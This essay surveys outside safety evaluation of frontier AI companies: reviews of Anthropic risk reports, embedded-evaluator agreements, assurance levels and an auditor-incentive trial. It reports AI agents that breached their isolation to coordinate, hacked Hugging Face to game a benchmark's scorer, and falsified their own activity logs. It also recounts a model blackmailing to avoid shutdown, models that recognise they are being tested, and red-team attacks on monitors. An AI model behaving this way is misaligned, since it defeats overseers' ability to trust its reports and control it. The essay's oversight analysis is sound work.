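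Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the document, so they could judge whether its reasoning was coherent but could not compare it with the company's records. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized their verdict: they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

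METR, which had far more access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is great. Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time its models reach the threshold.

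In February, Anthropic argued that its model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. In May, METR objected that research could accelerate dramatically without full automation. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research to consider how much AI speeds up the work. This answers METR's objection, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change. The new threshold is better, but it is also much closer to being met.

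METR's strongest public evidence is Anthropic's benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

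A faster pace does not show that AI caused it. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power and put the overall speed-up at about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the gain. A simple calculation shows how close this comes to the threshold:

- central estimate: 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8
- low end: 1 + 0.8 × (1.3 − 1) ≈ 1.2
- high end: 1 + 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 2.6

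On these figures, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace by October 2026, but it easily could have. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with research done without any AI would give a higher number. Whether AI has doubled the pace therefore depends on which baseline Anthropic's policy refers to. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the findings and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold.

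METR also polled and interviewed staff informally. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Progress had only doubled, so either they overestimated the effect or most of the gain went into work that hardly affects the pace of progress. Either explanation supports the doubts about staff surveys that METR raised in May.

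The 80% figure is the weakest part for an outside reader because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, including most of the evidence METR found convincing. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

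An external review may cover only part of a risk report. Neither review covered the section of the August report on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web considered that section the most serious because Anthropic disclosed there that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the whole report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

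### One assessment of four companies

A review of one company's report starts from the questions that company chose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose its own question and asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
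2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. Until it had approved any, it could leave the exercise without METR announcing this.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026, agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially easier within months.

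Because METR assessed companies rather than single products, it could include models the public never sees. But its public conclusions cover the four companies together, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The report is therefore useful to a government that wants to know how large the problem is, but much less useful to a customer choosing between Google and OpenAI.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it could not solidly defend the claim and the claim was not particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also contested redactions only when the material seemed important enough. Another problem is that companies could leave silently, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company, besides the four that finished, withdrew when it saw its private report.

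### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour, and they wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

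The investigators had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. After a first report, they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so they returned for two days in early August. A second report listed gaps in the records, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and supplied a fuller set. Return visits like these are sensible because investigators seldom know at the start which records are missing.

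The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Three people could not read it all, so they had other AI agents analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They describe those agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, to which Wijk and colleagues gave preliminary answers. The main findings were:

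- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible, which nobody had intended.
- The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.
- They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.
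- They looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained falsified passages, all of them small.

The last finding affects how far anyone can trust the rest, since the 7% includes only falsifications that the investigators detected. In 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine agents (30%) had received work directly or indirectly from one agent acting as coordinator. The sample was also small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

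OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies, and did not see its report before publication. They could not explain why many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July.

In late July, METR had published a list of questions for such inquiries, which The Decoder summarised. They included whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI gave a good account of what the agents did, but its scope excluded the training incidents and the remedies, so the public still cannot tell from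 it whether the same thing will happen again.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

An outside inquiry can also help uncover incidents before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like its own break-ins and found three. It found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the original search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

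### Why a clean result is weak evidence

How much a passed test should reassure anyone depends on how often a dangerous model would pass it too. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model always passes. If the test catches nine dangerous models in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%:

- 0.10 × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If dangerous models pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8%:

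- 0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8.2%

Nobody knows the real pass rate for dangerous models, and there are good reasons to fear that it is high.

A model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. The agents at OpenAI knew which benchmark they were working on and used a paper about it to work out how the scoring might catch them. They also planned around a check that they wrongly thought OpenAI had switched on. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its case that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Conversely, a model that behaves recklessly in what it takes for a test can do real damage if it is mistaken. The Claude models that carried out the break-ins had been told that they were in a simulation.

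Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can also fall short. Someone else may get more out of the model a month later with a better harness, so an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability should state how hard they tried to elicit one.

Some behaviour appears only outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently in METR's June test, which was a useful warning because the model was among those involved in July. But a test that runs each agent by itself cannot show what hundreds of agents do when they discover one another, and the agents achieved some things in July that no single agent could have done alone.

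Rare behaviour is hard to find even in a realistic test. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs, the true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as about 0.3% (roughly 3 ÷ the number of runs, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would act harmfully in about 3,000 of them.

Finding a fault is much stronger evidence than finding none. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Both times they found new vulnerabilities. A developer can fix each one and test the fix. If the outsiders had found nothing, it would have been hard to say whether the systems were sound or three weeks was too short.

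### The dispute over evidence of scheming

Alarming results can mislead as well. Researchers say a model is "scheming" when it secretly pursues aims its developers do not want. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 paper in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised much of the evidence for scheming. It said many studies relied on anecdotes, had no hypotheses or control conditions, rested on weak theory, and drew exaggerated conclusions. The institute compared them with research in the 1970s, when scientists excited by the idea of talking to apes read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

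The best-known example was an experiment by researchers at Anthropic. They gave each model access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that when a model found a harmless way to avoid shutdown, the researchers removed it, until the harmful option was the model's best remaining way to keep running. Most news coverage did not mention that the researchers had removed these alternatives.

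Lynch replied that the model could always have accepted being replaced, and that the purpose was to show people what the danger looks like. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said the team had always been open that this was a stress test and not normal use. Others objected to the breadth of the criticism. The institute had credited a study led by Greenblatt with a strong control condition and said that not every criticism applied to every paper. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, wanted machine-learning researchers to have more training in experimental design, but thought the field would still need quick, rougher studies because models change so fast.

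Both sides have a point, because the experiments answer different questions. The blackmail study shows that a model can behave this way, which disproves any claim that it never would. But researchers had closed off the alternatives, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would do it otherwise. José Orallo of Cambridge University said that safety researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and by what mechanism.

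The attack on Hugging Face weakens the suspicion that models misbehave only when researchers steer them into it, since nobody had arranged the situation to provoke an attack. But it is not a clear case of scheming in the strict sense, because the agents were trying to score well on the task OpenAI had given them and do not seem to have had a separate aim.

It also suggests how much the circumstances matter. The 700 attackers were at most about 7% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but 58% of the 1,200 that used the shared message board. Using the board may have led agents to join the attack, or agents already inclined to cheat may have been more likely to find it. A controlled experiment could separate these explanations if researchers assigned solvable and impossible tasks at random, gave only half the agents in each group a way to communicate, and recorded their predictions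 beforehand.

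## Agreeing on access, redaction and publication

The agreement that a company and an outside investigator sign before work begins strongly affects what the investigator can find out about the company's safety. OpenAI limited the investigators of the Hugging Face attack to an 18-day period, so they could not examine earlier incidents. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, and the terms became the subject of a public dispute.

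Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the company they are testing. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, notes that outsiders have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. That is too late to catch problems that arise in training or while staff use a model internally. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo therefore called for the same access as an employee, though seven weeks later it accepted much less.

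### Terms to settle before work starts

An agreement should answer at least these questions:

1. Which claims, models and dates can the evaluator examine, and who can widen the scope? Brundage and colleagues recommend also stating when the company may restrict or withdraw access.
2. Which systems and documents stay off limits? If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count this against it, as financial auditors do.
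3. Which staff can the evaluator talk to, and can they talk in private? In October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews, according to Reuters.
4. How long does the work last, and can the evaluator come back with further questions?
5. Does the company only correct errors in the report, or must it approve the text? When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.
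6. On what grounds can the company remove something? Trade secrets and security are reasonable grounds, but embarrassment isn't.
7. Can the evaluator tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters?
8. How must the evaluator protect what it learns? Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored company laptops or work on the premises, with penalties for leaks.
9. Can the evaluator work for a rival, at the same time or soon afterwards?
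10. Who settles disputes, and how quickly? Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator, so that an argument over access cannot stall the work.

Letting an evaluator describe redactions is a small concession for a company and helps readers a great deal. METR stated at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can take the absence of such a statement as a warning, but only if the evaluator normally includes one and is free to leave it out. METR also tries to mark where non-public evidence shaped its conclusions, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains.

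Companies have reason to worry about security, because an evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. In August, METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Reuters reports that the companies considered, as one precaution, having their own employees watch embedded teams at work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a test environment that the company cannot observe or influence, because a company that sees the tests can prepare its next model for them. Having employees watch would therefore damage the tests, and it would be better to control what the evaluators can carry out of the building.

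The companies also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Few organisations can do this work, and they are valuable partly because they have seen how several companies operate, so a ban on whole organisations would weaken evaluation. Companies planning a merger face a similar problem and use "clean teams", people who see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets could be misused. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company did impose a ban, it must apply to individuals rather than the whole organisation.

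### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four degrees of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level specifies a length of time, a depth of access, and the kind of conclusion these can support. In the table, grey-box access means seeing part of a model's inner workings, and white-box access means seeing all of them. Each level includes the access of the levels above it in the table.

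| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with reasoning text and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, the full safety argument, staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
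| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, any relevant employee | The company made no secret training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

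Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly. Brundage and colleagues consider an AAL-3 conclusion highly likely to be true, but would not expect someone who deeply distrusts the company to rely on it when the stakes are very high.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, which would include Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, co-wrote it, and OpenAI has since given all three organisations access. Evaluators naturally favour more access, but the levels were public ten months before OpenAI signed, so nobody designed them to make the company's terms look bad.

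One weakness of the scale is that it combines depth with breadth. A single level can't properly describe the work of an evaluator who studies one training run as thoroughly as AAL-3 requires but sees nothing else in the company.

### The October dispute over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

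Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear, in its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

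Neither reply contradicts the Reuters report. Anthropic was describing its "current" talks, and Reuters had also said that the talks had changed. OpenAI denied wanting to approve full reports, but it had held that power over METR's post in June. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without a company's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly, this clause could give a company nearly as much control as a right of approval.

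By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, which were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. Redaction terms cannot remove this pressure on evaluators, because a company can decline to renew the agreement.

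### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. According to Reuters, it is developing three tiers:

- In the first, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public.
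- In the third, the evaluator has access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic said it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

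SecureBio, the biology non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic can reasonably start a new evaluator with a small task, since it has to learn whether it can trust the evaluator with secrets. The right of approval is harder to justify, because redaction is enough to correct a mistake about confidential information, while approval also lets the company suppress a conclusion it dislikes. An evaluator hoping for promotion to a higher tier also has a reason to soften any criticism in its first report.

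METR's November review gives some idea of how the third tier works. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its unwelcome finding about the early-warning threshold, but it removed most of the reasoning behind the estimate of AI's share in the speed-up. Even under a narrow definition of what it can redact, a company may redact a lot, because the evidence for a conclusion may itself be a trade secret. The review is an imperfect test of the October terms because METR's 11 weeks of access must have begun by about 20 August, well before the announcement.

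### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. OpenAI promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each organisation has a different task and different terms.

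METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which the model earns rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample records of what the model did, checkpoints, and the output of OpenAI's monitors. thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

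Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce published three days before OpenAI's announcement, sets out the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

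Transluce controls its own report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models, although embedded evaluators are there largely because of those models. If it found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in such a model, the public report could not include that result. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. This is a useful safeguard, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

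Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but it does not check a claim on behalf of outsiders.

### Apollo's terms

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training or controls that keep it, or its successors, in line with the developers' intentions. thezvi quotes the four claims they will assess:

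1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will state the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo could not assess.

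UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes what Apollo can examine. Apollo gets relevant code and data, along with the results of training runs, including the rewards and the available reasoning text. It can also question checkpoints from the middle of training. This access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if it is technically infeasible to provide, if sharing it poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

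This last promise is valuable but hard to enforce. Only OpenAI knows why it withheld a record, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether extracting it was infeasible. The agreement would be stronger if OpenAI had to list each refusal with a reason and Apollo could publish the list.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio published, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

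Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if the monitor's logs show the gap. If OpenAI declines and the logs fall outside the agreed scope, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused to attest to something and that this weakens one of Apollo's conclusions.

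The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong or may be repeating gossip, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that an engineer's remark does not. But it works worst when the employee is right and the company would rather not confirm it. A fairer version would let Apollo publish a statement marked as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's denial beside it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

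On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the pilot had become narrower. It quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could hardly assess the third claim, since evidence from training doesn't show what models did when staff used them. The article warrants some caution because it doesn't say where Meinke made the remark, and it says that Transluce had already worked inside OpenAI, although Transluce's pilot was only due to begin that month.

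### The agreements compared

The table sets METR's terms at Anthropic beside the two OpenAI agreements with the most published detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Systems | Roughly what the company's risk staff can use | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitors | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
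| What the company can keep back | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything infeasible to provide, risky for security or protected as intellectual property | Any further access that Transluce requests |
| Findings the evaluator cannot publish | None on risks, incidents or practices | Employees' statements without attestation or other proof | Results on internal-only models |
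| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, but not unfavourable findings as such | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Can question them publicly | Can explain their effect | Can say whether they mattered |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is better than Apollo's or Transluce's on nearly every point. But Apollo's protects at least as clearly against redactions made for convenience, and the other two should copy Transluce's promise to publish every refused request.

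Neither company claims to have reached a particular assurance level. The placements below are the author's judgement.

| Arrangement | Closest level (author's judgement) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | AAL-2 | Broad internal access and interviews, but no access to model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | AAL-1 | One chapter of a report, and Anthropic must approve publication |
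| Apollo at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Months of work with training data, but OpenAI selects the staff and much of the evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | AAL-1 | Deep access, but to a single training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1 | Six weeks, few models, selected documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None | Mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's level would drop to AAL-1 if the December report is accurate. AAL-2 requires an auditor to repeat some of the company's tests and check that the tested model is the deployed one, so METR's level at Anthropic depends on how it uses its access, not only on having it.

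### The three dismissals

Shortly before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. thezvi says the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration, and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers, has since written that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer". All three researchers regard the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, and say the structure of the agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

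The public facts don't show who is right about the dismissals. A company is entitled to punish a real leak, and people who lose their jobs have reason to resent it. Either way, an OpenAI engineer who now talks to Apollo knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information with outsiders, and may prefer to say little.

An agreement can reduce this fear by having the company tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Private interviews would also help, which is presumably why METR asked for them. Apollo's terms offer less privacy, because OpenAI knows in advance which employees may speak.

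### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements fall well short of this, as critics say. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company sets different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they investigate. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, according to thezvi, who considers this the main job of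 an embedded evaluator.

In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the evaluators get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models. Beginning with pilots is sensible, and Transluce's planned follow-up shows that OpenAI intends some kind of second phase. This explains why OpenAI hasn't yet fulfilled the promise, but the November terms are still not employee-like. OpenAI would have done better to say openly that the pilots were a step towards the promise and to give a date for fulfilling the rest.

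"Employee-like" is also a poor standard, because employees have different levels of access. A salesperson at OpenAI sees less than Apollo will, and a senior researcher sees far more. Anthropic's wording is better because it specifies its risk assessment teams. METR's proposal, as quoted by Mother Jones, is better still because it would give testers the access to code and infrastructure that an employee "studying similar questions" would have.

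Brundage and colleagues, however, require continuous access to internal messages about safety only at AAL-3, so an evaluator could reach AAL-2 without it. By their assurance levels, the restrictions on staff and the narrow choice of systems are more serious shortcomings than the missing Slack messages.

### Can six people examine a large AI company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In his experience of security audits, small teams find real problems in the areas they reach but give false comfort about the rest. John Strand, who owns another security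 firm, was enthusiastic about the arrangement, mainly because companies rarely grant such access voluntarily.

Whether six people are enough depends on what they are looking for. Suppose that each of them reads 20 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 20 days, or 2,400 in all:

- if one transcript in 500 shows serious misbehaviour, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^2,400 ≈ 99%
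- if it is one in 100,000, the chance is about 2%

The company's size hardly affects these figures, since a random sample of 2,400 transcripts is about as informative when drawn from a billion as from a million. Six people can therefore detect common failures by reading, but they have to rely on automated searches for rare ones. The Hugging Face investigators found that the AI agents they used for such searches were unreliable.

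Much of the work is checking a company's arguments rather than reading transcripts. A small team can find the flaw in an argument, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey, but it can examine only a few arguments at a time. METR's November review took 11 weeks for one section. Anthropic's last two risk reports came out six months apart, so at that pace a team could examine about two sections in depth between reports.

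The same number of people can also be enough for one job and too few for another. Apollo's six have 24 person-months for four claims, or roughly 500 working days. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had three people on site for six days, or 18 working days. Lack of staff is therefore unlikely to be Apollo's main problem at OpenAI. METR's six at Anthropic have much wider access and no comparable list of claims, so Krell's objection applies mostly to them.

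Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. More evaluators would help, but each would be another person who could leak a secret. In the meantime, METR could list in each report the areas it did not reach, and choose some of the areas it does examine at random so that Anthropic's staff cannot predict where it will look.

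## Choosing and paying the tester

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided which evaluators to admit, and each will decide which to invite back. A company keeps this power even when it offers generous terms of access. A tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible wordings, or to drop a minor criticism, without being dishonest.

Testers can face strong pressure to avoid harsh reports. In an invented example, a review earns a tester $2 million, and a harsh report lowers its chance of getting the next review from 90% to 50%. The harsh report costs the tester 0.4 × $2 million = $800,000 in expected income. A charity that tests for free loses no fee, but its chance of getting access to the next model falls just as much. NPR calls the balance of power between evaluators and companies lopsided.

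### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

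Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
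3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it.

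| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

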